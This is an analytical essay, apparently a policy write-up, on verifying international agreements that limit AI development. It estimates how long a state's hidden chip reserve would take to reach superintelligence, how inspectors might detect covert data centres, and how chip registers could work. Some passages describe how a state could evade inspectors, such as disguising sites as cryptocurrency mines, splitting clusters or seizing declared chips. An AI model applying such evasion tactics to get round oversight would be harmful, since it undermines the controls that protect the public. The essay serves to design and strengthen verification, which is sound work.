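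The state wouldn't know which 82 per cent unless it tested them. Nitze argued that secret Soviet missiles would become less reliable without flight tests, and the same is true of servers that nobody switches on. Running a small sample now and then would help, but it wouldn't give the staff practice with the whole cluster. That practice matters more with Chinese chips because, according to IFP, Huawei's software often malfunctions and is hard to fix, especially in large clusters.

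Better methods make the chips that survive storage more useful. If methods improve threefold a year, a training run on the same chips would achieve 81 times as much after four years, which far outweighs any plausible losses in storage. But the state has to get those methods. Under Plan A it could read them, including some that the declared projects weren't allowed to use, because companies would publish their algorithms before regulators decided which were too dangerous. Forethought points out that a defector could gain a big advantage almost at once by using all the banned ones. Under a halt, fewer new methods would come from outside, and the state couldn't test any on idle chips. A state that expects a long halt therefore has more reason to run its chips than to store them.

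### What happens to the reserve's share

Even without ageing, a reserve matters less in a race as everyone else adds chips. If the world's stock grows g-fold a year, the reserve's share after t years is its starting share divided by g^t. AI 2027, an older forecast, projected that the world's stock would grow 2.25-fold a year for three years. The table extends that rate to ten years for illustration, starting with 100,000 H100e hidden out of a world total of 22 million.

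| Chip production | Share at the start | After 2 years | After 5 years | After 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continues, 2.25-fold growth | 0.45% | 0.09% | 0.008% | 0.0001% |
| Stops, and no chips fail | 0.45% | 0.45% | 0.45% | 0.45% |
| Stops, and chips fail at the rates above | 0.45% | 0.58% | 0.82% | 1.5% |

If production stops, the reserve's share rises, because other people's chips wear out in use while the hidden ones sit unused. But a ban on training better models doesn't by itself stop production. MIRI's draft treaty tracks new chips from the factory and lets people keep buying them for existing models, so a reserve's share would shrink under that treaty as well.

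### The chips a state has already declared

For most states that could afford a hidden reserve, declared chips are a much larger source of compute than the reserve. If China had signed an agreement at the end of 2025, hidden 100,000 of its roughly 2 million H100e and declared the rest, it would have had about 19 times as much declared compute as hidden compute. The declared chips would also have been installed already in staffed data centers, so China could have skipped the first stage of the breakout by seizing them.

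Seizure has the disadvantage of giving immediate warning. Inspectors would know something was wrong when soldiers forced them out of the building, but they might not notice for weeks that a reserve was running.

Declared chips might also be unable to run without a valid licence. Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, proposes putting thousands of small security blocks into every AI chip. The blocks would check the licence's digital signature, and a random number generated for each new licence would prevent anyone from reusing an old one. A state that seized such chips would have to defeat a great many blocks on each one. The design is untested, but if it worked, it would favour hidden reserves over declared chips, because chips put away before the agreement wouldn't have the blocks.

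Plan A combines a lock of this kind with data centres sited within the rival's reach. American chips would need regular encrypted "continue" messages from China, and Chinese chips would need them from America. If either power broke the deal, its rival would stop sending the messages and destroy the data centres. Plan A calls this mutually assured compute destruction.

### Davidson's objection to Plan A

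The plan needs such a drastic threat because it would create far more compute than any hidden reserve could hold. Tom Davidson, who wrote Forethought's critique, compares this compute to dry tinder piled up inside a city with a fire at its gates. The plan holds back software while the world's stock of chips grows about 10,000-fold by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold increase in compute would make an intelligence explosion five times faster. At that rate, an explosion that would otherwise take a year would take two weeks if the deal collapsed in 2033, and less than a day if it collapsed in 2040.

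Those speeds may be exaggerated. One reader of Forethought's critique objected that some research has to happen in sequence. If an experiment takes a week to produce a result, adding chips won't make it faster. This is a good reason to doubt the figure of less than a day, which extrapolates a rule of thumb across four tenfold increases. But Davidson's argument doesn't depend on that figure. An explosion lasting a month would still leave little time to respond, and several countries and companies would have the chips to start one. Each would be tempted to go first out of fear of the others.

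Plan A's main answer to a sudden breakout is the threat of mutual destruction. Davidson questions whether anyone would carry out that threat. He raised the problem before publication, and *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* describes his criticism as constructive. He argues that the rival might take days to detect a violation, and the defector could use that time to send troops to guard its data centres or copy its model somewhere safe. The rival would then have to choose to lose its own data centres as well. To stop the defector from rebuilding, it would also have to destroy chip factories and robots, which by then would make up most of both economies. Davidson notes that Nvidia has already lobbied successfully against export controls, which cost far less.

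In an exchange with the AI Futures Project, the blogger 1a3orn points out that nuclear deterrence can rely on radar to show whether missiles are in the air, but a dangerous AI project might come to light only when a panel of quarrelling experts agreed that it existed. A government might also trigger the destruction for other reasons, such as having an economy that depended less on chips than its rival's did. 1a3orn's broader complaint is that the plan has no procedure for settling disputes. The project replied that research transparency and mutual destruction would still be a significant improvement on the status quo.

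Other countries would also have to agree to host the data centres. The blogger thezvi, in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, quotes a sceptic who can't imagine Canadian voters accepting thousands of Chinese data centres on the grounds that Canada is a soft target for the United States. thezvi thinks finding hosts is one of the easier problems if they are paid enough.

Davidson would instead start by limiting chips and letting software improve slowly. That would leave much less compute to seize, and the parties could add chips later if needed, whereas persuading anyone to destroy existing chips would be very hard. He admits that software is more likely to leak to hidden projects, which is one of the main reasons the AI Futures Project prefers to grow compute. The choice depends partly on which kind of cheating worries the parties more, because limiting chips slows a breakout with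 declared compute but makes each hidden chip matter more.

### When a hidden reserve adds anything

Even after mutual destruction of the declared data centres, a hidden reserve would add little, because each country would still have its declared chips in storage. Forethought puts China's share of these at 8 per cent, the same as its share of the world's compute before the deal. If the total in storage also matched the world's compute when the deal began, and that was 200 million H100e, China would have 16 million in storage. A hidden reserve of 100,000 would add 0.6 per cent to that, and a million would add 6 per cent. A hidden stock that was already running would be worth more, because its owner could use it for weeks or months while everyone else was still unpacking their chips.

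A reserve adds more for a state that has few declared chips, or whose rivals can lock or destroy all its declared chips, including any in storage. It adds most if the parties dismantle the chip industry. A state could also use the reserve to replace failed chips, which would largely resolve the objection that the ten-year project in Kokotajlo's scenario would wear out its hardware. If half the chips in use fail every five years, each working chip needs about 1.4 replacements over ten years. A state with 100,000 hidden H100e could therefore keep about 40,000 running for that long by storing the other 60,000 as replacements.

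## How long a hidden project would take

In one branch of *AI 2040*, China runs a covert project with about 500,000 H100e while Plan A is in force. By one reader's interpretation, the project would reach superintelligence around 2044. The declared projects reach it in 2040 in the main scenario, so the hidden one would finish about four years later.

The AI Futures Project estimates how long a hidden project would take using a model of AI progress and a model of secret sites. The time depends on how many chips the project starts with, what share of them it uses for research, how many methods developed elsewhere reach it, and how much AI speeds up its work. Inspectors may also find the project before it finishes. The central figures here come from comments the authors made after publishing the scenario, and their current estimates may differ.

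In the scenario, the world has about 200 million H100e at the start of 2029 and uses half of them for AI research and development. A hidden project has no customers to serve, so it can use nearly all its chips for research. It still has only 1/200 as much research compute as the rest of the world.

The world total seems reasonable. AI 2027, the same group's earlier scenario, projected in 2025 that the world would have 100 million H100e by December 2027, growing 2.25-fold a year. At that rate, the total would reach 225 million by December 2028. The projection implies about 18 million at the end of 2025, compared with about 22 million implied by Epoch AI's figures.

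The size of the hidden stock is easier to dispute. The figure of 500,000 is only a third of the project's median estimate of what China could divert, though that median doesn't account for detection. The scenario also assumes that America "makes only good choices", as *Introducing Plan A* puts it. A less careful government might miss more chips.

### Ten years to do one year's work

The pause takes full effect in early 2030, and superintelligence would have arrived in 2031 if the companies had kept racing. The reader who worked out the 2044 date was therefore baffled that the hidden project would need more than ten years to do one year of work, especially when it can read nearly everything the declared projects discover.

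One of the authors replied that compute is a key driver of progress and that the hidden project has far less of it. The author was unsure how many methods would leak to the project, and did not confirm or correct the reader's date.

The reply is right that a year of racing is not a fixed amount of time. It is the work that companies with 100 million research chips would do in a year. A simple formula converts it into time for a smaller project:

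years needed = years of racing left × (gap in research compute)^ε

The elasticity, ε, measures how strongly the speed of research depends on compute. If ε is 1, a project with half the compute works at half the speed, and if ε is 0, compute makes no difference. The table assumes that one year of racing is left and that no methods leak. Its last column compares the hidden project with a single leading company that has a fifth of the world's research chips, because one company could win the race.

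| ε | Effect of ten times the compute on research speed | Years needed, 200-fold gap | Years needed, 40-fold gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 2 times | 5 | 3 |
| 0.5 | 3 times | 14 | 6 |
| 0.7 | 5 times | 41 | 13 |
| 1 | 10 times | 200 | 40 |

The hidden project could easily need ten years, because with a 200-fold gap in compute, that only requires an ε of 0.43 or higher. The AI Futures Project's rule of thumb, that ten times as much compute makes an intelligence explosion five times faster, corresponds to an ε of 0.7. But nobody has tested that rule, and if ε were 0.3, the reader's estimate would be much closer to the truth than the scenario's.

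The right gap is also debatable. Racing companies repeat one another's experiments, so 100 million chips divided among them achieve less than the same number would in one project. But the companies also learn from one another, which makes the 40-fold gap too favourable to the hidden project.

The hidden project probably has more than a year of racing to make up. One of the scenario's researchers says the deal starts about a year before AI can take over coding, and superintelligence would come some time after that. The racers would also have far more compute for training the final model, so a project with a small fraction of their chips would have to find more efficient methods or train for much longer.

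### How far leaked methods would carry it

The table leaves out everything the hidden project learns from others. RAND, an American research institute, warns that the theft or leakage of algorithmic insights could save a rival years of work. To include this, let λ be the progress that leaked methods add each year, measured in years of racing:

years needed = years of racing left ÷ (gap^−ε + λ)

Plan A gives a rough idea of λ. Its declared projects take about ten years, from 2030 to 2040, to make the progress they would have made in one year of racing, so on average they advance at a tenth of racing speed. If better methods account for half of that progress and the hidden project can use all of them, λ is 0.05.

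With an ε of 0.7 and a 200-fold gap, the hidden project would then need 13.4 years, so it would finish close to the reader's date of 2044. The project's actual model may arrive at that date differently. If these values are about right, two-thirds of the hidden project's progress would come from other people's research, and without leaks it would take 41 years.

The estimate therefore depends heavily on whether Plan A can hold back better methods. A commenter reports that one of the scenario's authors conceded on a podcast that transparency alone won't slow research enough, and that most of the slowdown will have to come from regulators. Another reader doubted that regulators could slow research by more than half. If methods improved at half the speed they would in an AI race and the hidden project could use half of the improvements, λ would be 0.25 and the project would finish in under four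 years. If it could use only a tenth of the improvements, λ would be the original value of 0.05.

Some of the improvements would help little on a small stock of chips. The formula doesn't account for this, so it is unreliable for very small projects. For example, it implies that a project with hardly any chips could reach superintelligence in 20 years just by reading papers.

The reader raised another problem that the reply didn't address. The hidden project seems to reach the level of top human experts only in 2043, years after the declared projects have AI that good and people everywhere are using it, so the hidden project might be able to start from that AI instead. Plan A tries to prevent this by keeping the models' parameters secret. If spies stole such a model in 2035, and a race from that level to superintelligence would have taken three months, the hidden project would need about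 three and a half years to reach superintelligence. It would finish in 2038 or 2039, ahead of the declared projects.

### When AI does the research

So far the formula treats AI's help with research as part of the racing speed. But a hidden project might get less help than the racers, or it might get so much help that its progress keeps accelerating.

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion* considers whether AI systems that could run the whole cycle of AI development, from choosing research questions to testing new models, would set off an intelligence explosion.

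AI 2027's *Takeoff Forecast* shows one way to estimate how long a hidden project would take. It divides the path to superintelligence into milestones and estimates how long human researchers would take to get from each one to the next without AI. It then estimates how much the AI available at each milestone would speed up the work, and assumes the speed-up grows between milestones. The method assumes that training compute doesn't grow, which suits a project with a fixed stock of hidden chips.

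Suppose a stage would take human researchers ten years. If AI makes the work five times faster at the start of the stage and 25 times faster at the end, and the speed-up grows by a steady percentage as the work advances, the stage takes one year. If the hidden project has too few chips for experiments and its speed-up grows only from two times to ten times, the stage takes two and a half years. A shortage of compute therefore slows the project directly and also reduces how much AI can speed it up.

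The acceleration can sustain itself only if each improvement makes the researchers productive enough to offset the greater difficulty of finding the next one. Cunningham and colleagues calculated that breaking even would take a 15 per cent gain in research productivity for each point on the Epoch Capabilities Index. They estimated the actual gain at roughly 9 per cent and rising.

On the simplest reading, each new point takes 15 per cent more research than the one before. The table applies this to a project that needs two months to gain its first point and must gain 30 in total, slightly more than the difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5. Both figures are illustrative, since nobody knows what superintelligence would score.

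| Gain in research productivity per point | Time for the 30th point | Time for all 30 points |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9.6 years | 72 years |
| 9 per cent | 9 months | 12 years |
| 15 per cent | 2 months | 5 years |
| 20 per cent | 3 weeks | 3 years |

With the same chips and starting point, the project takes 12 years at 9 per cent, slowing down as it goes, but only three years at 20 per cent, because it speeds up. If the effect is still rising, a project that slows down at first could start to speed up halfway through.

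A hidden project probably gains less from each point than the companies behind the 9 per cent estimate do, because its AI researchers would spend more time waiting for chips, even though a chip stock of this size could run plenty of these researchers. But this feedback is so uncertain that the project could take three years instead of more than ten, and the simple formula doesn't capture that uncertainty.

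### Which assumptions matter most

The next table starts from the 13-year estimate and changes one assumption at a time, holding the feedback from AI research constant.

| Assumption | Years to superintelligence |
|---|---|
| 500,000 hidden H100e, ε of 0.7, λ of 0.05, one year of racing left | 13 |
| 200,000 hidden H100e | 16 |
| 1.5 million hidden H100e | 10 |
| Research depends less on compute (ε of 0.5) | 8 |
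| No methods leak | 41 |
| Twice as much leaks (λ of 0.1) | 8 |
| The agreement starts three months before superintelligence would have arrived | 3 |
| The agreement starts three years before | 40 |
| Half the chips fail every five years, with no replacements | 16 |

Having seven and a half times as many hidden chips shortens the project only from 16 years to ten, because most of its progress comes from leaks. Still, a few years could decide who reaches superintelligence first. On these assumptions, a project with 1.4 million hidden chips would finish at about the same time as the declared projects, in 2040. The AI Futures Project's median estimate of the number of chips diverted before the deal is slightly higher than 1.4 million.

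The starting date matters more, because a later start leaves the state less work to do and gives it more chips to hide. One of the scenario's researchers says things look very good if the deal starts a year before AI can take over coding, and even better if it starts earlier. Covert projects would be much more worrying if the deal started after AI could take over coding.

The team's own forecasts leave little time. When a reader asked how its timelines had changed, one author gave a median of 2028 or 2029 but didn't say for which milestone. If the author meant automated coding, a deal signed in 2029, as in the scenario, would have about an even chance of starting less than a year before automated coding arrives, or after it.

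### The chance of discovery

A longer project also gives inspectors more time to find it. If they have a constant chance p of finding it each year, the chance that it stays hidden for t years is (1 − p)^t. At 10 per cent a year, a four-year project has a 66 per cent chance of finishing undiscovered, and a 14-year project has a 23 per cent chance.

There is little evidence for choosing p. The reader who proposed dismantling the chip industry thought spies would have more than a 70 per cent chance of finding a covert project. If the chance were the same each year, 70 per cent over 14 years would be only about 8 per cent a year.

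The AI Futures Project expects detection to improve. In the scenario, by 2040 governments are very confident that no covert project exists, because they have reliable lie detectors and ways to check what an AI system is doing without exposing private data. The author who replied to the ten-years objection thought inspectors would very likely find a project of this size even without these inventions, but was less sure.

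The lie detectors are far from certain. In another comment, the team puts the chance of getting them at about two-thirds in a world that pauses AI at the level of top human experts. The team also says that Plan A's merits don't depend on them. That may be true of the plan as a whole, but governments' confidence that nobody is cheating depends partly on them. If the lie detectors didn't arrive until the late 2030s, they would be too late to catch a project that needed eight years.

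### Why MIRI thinks some hidden chips are tolerable

MIRI reaches a similarly reassuring conclusion about a halt, although a halt gives a hidden project more time. Scher and colleagues expect their halt to last "potentially decades", and a 14-year project would finish well within that. The MIRI researcher who guessed that 10,000 to 500,000 H100e would escape inspectors still thought this would probably be too little compute to be a major concern, but admitted that this is hard to predict.

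The hidden stock of compute would shrink over time. MIRI's proposal would also restrict research, so few new methods would leak.

These reasons are stronger together than separately. Suppose the parties sign a halt when the world has 22 million H100e, half of them used for research, and superintelligence would take another four years of racing. If ε is 0.7, nothing leaks and half the hidden chips fail every five years, a hidden stock of 500,000 H100e would do as much research in its working life as the racing companies would have done in 14 months. A stock of 10,000 would do about four weeks' worth, so neither would ever reach superintelligence.

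The larger stock is dangerous if research depends less on compute. With an ε of 0.3, a state with that stock would finish in about 13 years even as its chips failed, while a state with the smaller one would still never finish. So MIRI's confidence seems justified for the bottom of its range but not the top. A state would also do better than in this calculation if it had hidden spare chips or if its AI researchers improved themselves quickly.

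MIRI relies on stopping the researchers as well as the chips. One of its researchers compares auditors inside AI companies to the two resident inspectors that the American nuclear regulator keeps at every nuclear power plant. About 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences, but the few hundred who matter most would be much easier to watch. Watching people works only while people do the research. MIRI expects verification to become harder once AI systems take over that work, and gives this as one of its main reasons for wanting an agreement soon.

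The researcher also expects harsh enforcement, arguing that leaders who believed superintelligence would probably kill everyone would demand whatever inspections they needed and destroy the AI infrastructure of any country that refused. That threat might deter a government from starting a covert project, but it would do less to deter a government that doubted the danger or thought its rivals were already cheating.

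Some critics object that under a halt, nobody would know what a covert project could achieve. MIRI's researcher discusses one possible answer, a closely supervised "shadow" project run by the international authorities with only as many chips as they think a cheater could have. This could replace guesses about elasticity and feedback with measurements. The researcher sometimes sees the idea as a routine security test and sometimes as a dangerous pursuit of a threat that may not exist. The project would have to develop methods that the treaty forbids, and a real covert project could use them if they leaked.

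## The smallest violation that verification must catch

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries don't divert civilian nuclear material to weapons. Its inspectors must not lose track of a "significant quantity" of material, which is 8 kg of plutonium or 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"* (Moore, 2025) explains that this is roughly the amount at which nobody can rule out that a state could make a bomb. It is not the minimum a bomb needs, partly because it allows for material lost in processing.

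Safeguards aim to detect the diversion of a significant quantity within the minimum time needed to make a bomb, according to Roberts in *Can IAEA Safeguards Work If Nuclear Power Grows*. Inspectors therefore have to visit often enough that a state can't divert that much between visits. FDD (2017), a Washington think tank, describes separate checks for a sudden diversion and for material that disappears over a longer period, usually a year. If inspectors miss one of these goals, that isn't in itself evidence of cheating. An IAEA guide lists the probability of detection as a further objective.

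Even these figures are in dispute, and they depend on budgets and politics as well as physics. The US Department of Energy uses 4 kg for plutonium because it makes different assumptions about the adversary. *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* repeats a proposal by the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, to cut the quantities about eightfold, to roughly 1 kg for plutonium. Moore points out that halving the plutonium figure would require about twice as many inspections from an agency already short of money.

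### Why an AI quantity would not stay fixed

An AI counterpart would be the smallest hidden stock of chips that might give a state a meaningful advantage, and the time the chips would take to provide it. These two figures would quantify Nitze's test, that inspectors must detect a significant violation in time to respond.

Verification would need more than one threshold. The IAEA sets a higher quantity for uranium enriched to less than 20 per cent (75 kg of uranium-235) than for highly enriched uranium, and a state would have to process the less enriched material further before using it in a weapon. The value of hidden chips also depends on what else the state has. A state starting from a strong permitted model could carry out a substantial post-training run on 1,000 H100e in about four months. Without such a model, a state with 10,000 H100e would need two months just to repeat GPT-4's training.

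The compute needed for a given AI capability, unlike the plutonium needed for a bomb, can also fall quickly from year to year. Scher and colleagues point out that if better methods cut it threefold a year, the clusters that inspectors have to find shrink at the same rate. A job that takes 10,000 H100e today would take about 1,100 in two years and 120 in four. In just under six years it would fit on 16 H100e, the most that their draft treaty allows outside a monitored facility. If methods improved only 1.5-fold a year, reaching 16 H100e would take about 16 years.

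A state that wants to keep up with the frontier instead needs a growing quantity of covert compute. If it needs one per cent of the declared projects' compute, and they double their compute every year, the number of hidden chips it needs also doubles every year. A managed-pace agreement might therefore need two quantities for verification to detect, one that rises over time and one that falls.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* concludes that no agreement can indefinitely prevent violations at a fixed level of compute or capability. It suggests using verification to watch the most advanced systems, so that others can prepare defences before those capabilities spread. The parties would then have to revise their thresholds regularly. The IAEA still uses the uranium quantities it published in 1980, but leaving thresholds unchanged for that long would not work for AI. The draft treaty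 by Scher and colleagues would let the head of its technical body change a limit immediately in an emergency. The change would lapse after 30 days unless the United States and China both approved it.

### The limits in existing proposals

Existing proposals mostly limit the size of a training run. Scher and colleagues would forbid new training runs above 10^24 FLOP and runs above 10^23 FLOP that further train existing models. They would require approval for any other run above 10^22 FLOP. Koopmanschap and Barten collected the limits in three other proposals from 2025: *Building the Pause Button*, *A Narrow Path* and *Keep the Future Human*.

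The table shows how long different stocks would take to reach each limit at 40 per cent utilisation.

| Limit | 16 H100e | 1,000 H100e | 10,000 H100e | 100,000 H100e |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^22 FLOP: approval needed (Scher and colleagues) | 18 days | 7 hours | 42 minutes | 4 minutes |
| 10^23 FLOP: ban on further training (Scher and colleagues) | 6 months | 3 days | 7 hours | 42 minutes |
| 10^24 FLOP: ban on new training (Scher and colleagues) | 5 years | 29 days | 3 days | 7 hours |
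| 10^25 FLOP: ban (*Building the Pause Button*) or licence needed (the other two) | 50 years | 10 months | 29 days | 3 days |
| 10^27 FLOP: ban (*A Narrow Path* and *Keep the Future Human*) | 5,000 years | 80 years | 8 years | 10 months |

Scher and colleagues assume 8-bit arithmetic and 50 per cent utilisation, so they give shorter times for 16 H100s: about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24. The times for further training are probably too short, since reinforcement learning uses chips less efficiently. At 10 per cent utilisation, 16 H100e would need two years to reach 10^23 FLOP.

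*A Narrow Path* and *Keep the Future Human* also limit cluster speed. *A Narrow Path* requires a licence for clusters above 10^17 FLOP/s (roughly 100 H100e) and bans those above 10^19 FLOP/s (roughly 10,000 H100e). *Keep the Future Human* sets both limits ten times higher. These limits reinforce the limits on training, because a cluster just below the *Narrow Path* ban would need eight years to reach 10^27 FLOP.

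*Verifying International Agreements on AI* describes methods meant to oversee activity on the scale of thousands of high-end chips running for several months, though it doesn't propose a limit. For example, 3,000 H100s running for three months would perform about 9 × 10^24 FLOP. This scale is meant to rise as the frontier advances, and the paper suggests that inspectors might look only at uses of hundreds of thousands of chips. If the threshold were 200,000 H100e for three months, or 6 × 10^26 FLOP, a hidden stock of 100,000 H100e would need six months to reach it.

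The parties would have to decide separately which violations inspectors must be able to catch, because none of these limits is a detection goal. The IAEA's rules forbid diverting even a gram of plutonium to a weapon, but the agency plans its inspections around 8 kg. A state could pass 10^24 FLOP and gain nothing, because it could legally use a better model that existed before the treaty, but it could gain a lot from a smaller run that improved such a model.

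### What inspectors can find

Koopmanschap and Barten estimated how well inspectors could find data centres of four sizes if nobody was trying to hide them. The data centre counts in the table come from a 2023 study they cite. These counts include data centres of every kind and are probably incomplete.

| Size of site | Power | What it looks like from outside | Data centres at least this large | Can inspectors find it? |
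|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 H100e | 100 MW | Large buildings with heavy cooling equipment | No estimate | Yes |
| 10,000 H100e | 10 MW | A fairly small building with unusually large cooling equipment | 335 to 1,325 | Mostly, by satellite |
| 1,000 H100e | 1 MW | A building with chillers like those on a hospital or supermarket | 1,325 to 30,000 | Much harder |
| 100 H100e | 100 kW | A 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning | 10,000 to 30,000 | Not from its appearance or power use |

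Satellites are most useful for detecting sites of 10 MW and above, because sites that large need cooling towers or big water-cooled chillers. A building for 10,000 H100e might cover only 2,000 square metres. In the United States, 3 per cent of commercial buildings up to 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 43 per cent of larger ones, so a small building with a row of towers is conspicuous. A 1 MW site can use the same air-cooled equipment as an ordinary business.

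The 10 MW line is much less certain than the table suggests. It comes from one test of a program that looks for data centres in satellite images. The program found every site above 10 MW in the sample and missed all four below it. Koopmanschap and Barten say the result shows that detection is possible at 10 MW but doesn't establish the smallest site that anyone could find. All these ratings are judgements based on public information, and intelligence agencies may do better. Scher and colleagues reach similar conclusions, judging that sites with 10,000 chips are probably fairly easy to find. They are unsure about sites with 1,000 chips and expect difficulty below 100.

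A cheating state will also try to hide its sites. It could generate its own electricity, so that no utility recorded the load, or disguise a site as something else, such as a cryptocurrency mine. The US government has identified 137 cryptocurrency mines with a combined capacity of about 10,000 MW, so the average mine could draw as much power as 75,000 H100e. If the site were underground, inspectors could listen for vibrations from its cooling equipment, but they would need sensors nearby and a reason to suspect that location. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that nobody can rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100e, though the larger ones would be difficult to conceal.

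The state can also divide its chips among sites too small to find. Under Epoch AI's rule for dispersed training, splitting 100,000 H100e into 100 sites of 1,000 would cut effective compute 2.5-fold, to the equivalent of 40,000 H100e in one place. No single site would stand out from the air, so a state that can accept that loss could hide more than 10 MW in total.

### How the chance of detection adds up

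If inspectors have the same chance p of finding a project each year, their chance of finding it within t years is 1 − (1 − p)^t. Since nobody knows p, the rates in the table are only examples.

| Length of project | 5% a year | 10% a year | 20% a year | 50% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 3% | 5% | 11% | 29% |
| 2 years | 10% | 19% | 36% | 75% |
| 5 years | 23% | 41% | 67% | 97% |
| 13 years | 49% | 75% | 95% | Over 99% |

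Modest inspections would probably catch a project that needed 13 years, the central estimate for 500,000 hidden chips under Plan A, but they would usually miss a six-month training run.

Detection also has to leave time to respond. If the other parties need a year to agree on a response and carry it out, they have to find a five-year project within its first four years. With a 20 per cent chance of detection each year, their chance of finding it in time is 59 per cent, compared with 67 per cent over the full five years. For a two-year project the chance is 20 per cent, and for a six-month project it is zero. To have a 90 per cent chance of finding the project with a year to spare, they would need a yearly chance of detection of 17 per cent for a 13-year project, 44 per cent for a five-year one and 90 per cent for a two-year one.

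The formula assumes that inspectors have the same chance each year of finding any project that is still hidden, which is too optimistic if some projects are much better hidden than others. Suppose half of all projects face a 20 per cent chance of discovery each year and the other half face none. The average chance is 10 per cent in the first year, but after 13 years inspectors would have found 47 per cent of the projects, not the 75 per cent in the table. Further years of the same inspections would find few more, because almost all the remaining projects would be ones that those inspections can't find.

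Splitting a project among many sites gives inspectors more chances to find it. If each of ten sites has an independent 5 per cent chance of discovery each year, inspectors have a 40 per cent chance of finding at least one in a given year. They might then trace the others through shared staff or suppliers. A state would have to weigh this risk against the advantage of smaller sites.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* notes that a state will cheat by whichever method inspectors are least likely to catch. If inspectors have a 50 per cent yearly chance of finding a hidden site but only a 5 per cent chance of noticing that a declared data centre is running a forbidden job, the state will use the declared data centre. Spending more on satellites to find hidden sites wouldn't raise that 5 per cent chance.

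Detection can be useful even if it isn't certain. The IAEA expects the risk of early detection to deter states, though it calls the level of deterrence "essentially non-quantifiable".

### What a strict limit would cost

The obvious response to so much uncertainty is to set limits well below the level that seems dangerous. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests such a margin because violations can add up. A state could combine a small hidden stock of chips with a little secret use of its declared ones, without either one breaking a limit. The paper gives the example of setting the limit for each type of violation at half the total that would matter.

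Such a margin wouldn't last long. If methods improve threefold a year, a twofold margin is gone in under eight months and a tenfold margin in about two years. If an agreement slowed progress to 1.5-fold a year, the same margins would last about 20 months and nearly six years.

The effect on ordinary computing depends on what the limit applies to. The 16-chip rule would affect few individuals, since 16 H100s cost about $500,000. Owners of larger clusters could usually leave them where they are, under monitoring. Owners of small clusters might have to move their chips to a monitored data centre and use them remotely, as cloud customers already do.

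The 10^22 FLOP limit would be far more intrusive. A run of that size takes about 7,000 H100-hours, or $14,000 at $2 an hour. A university group would have to show inspectors all its code and data and get written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, and either country could refuse. The protein model ESM-2 took about four times this much compute, and ESM3 and Evo 2 would exceed the limit above which training is banned. Scher and colleagues would allow exemptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars, so somebody would have to decide which projects deserved one.

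Lower limits also mean more places to inspect. The IAEA monitors over 700 nuclear facilities. The number of data centres above 10 MW in the 2023 study is of the same order, but the number above 100 kW is 14 to 43 times the number of facilities the IAEA monitors. Most of these data centres don't do AI work, but inspectors would need a way to tell which ones do. Better methods could eventually make home computers powerful enough to matter. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor those and think it would be wrong to try, which is one of their reasons for proposing restrictions on research.

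A strict limit on keeping large sets of chips outside monitored facilities seems easier to justify than an equally strict limit on training, because few people own that many chips, but many researchers might reasonably want to spend $14,000 on a training run.

### Counting chips instead of searching for buildings

Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that as the amount of compute that matters falls, finding hidden sites is the part of verification most likely to fail. Tracking chips is less affected, because a chip is no harder to follow to a small building than to a large one. Inspectors would record each new AI chip at the factory and follow it through packaging and testing to a monitored data centre. This is feasible because TSMC of Taiwan makes almost all of the most advanced processors and dominates the packaging that joins them to their memory. If inspectors couldn't track a factory's output,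 the factory would have to stop making AI chips.

Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, countries would update their registers at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving chips. A broken chip would count as working until inspectors certified its destruction, so a state couldn't explain missing chips by saying they had failed.

A register would also let inspectors check a small random sample. Suppose a country declares 10 million chips but has secretly moved 10,000 of them, or 0.1 per cent. If inspectors choose 3,000 chips at random and ask to see them, they have a 95 per cent chance of picking at least one that is missing. The odds are the same whether the missing chips are in one warehouse or a thousand basements. But this works only if inspectors can tell the chips apart and the state cannot swap in substitutes or bring missing chips back before the visit.

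Tracking has gaps, however. Thieves could take chips in transit, and a state with its own chip industry could underreport production. The largest gap is the chips made before tracking began. Sampling a register can't reveal a chip that was never on it, and public records leave roughly a million chips unaccounted for.

After the older nuclear safeguards missed the undeclared sites that Baker describes, the IAEA began a programme in 1993 to check that states' declarations were complete as well as correct. Verifiers of an AI agreement would need to do the same, using intelligence agencies, whistleblowers and old sales records to look for chips missing from the register.

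The search for hidden sites would be much more manageable if tracking worked, because inspectors would be looking only for what remained from before tracking began. Koopmanschap and Barten therefore expect the search to matter mainly when an agreement begins. They also caution against putting most research into finding hidden sites just because it is the weakest part of verification, since progress may be easier elsewhere.

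Governments could start tracking new chips before they agree on any limit. As long as the world's stock of chips doubles every year, each year of delay roughly doubles the number that have never been registered.
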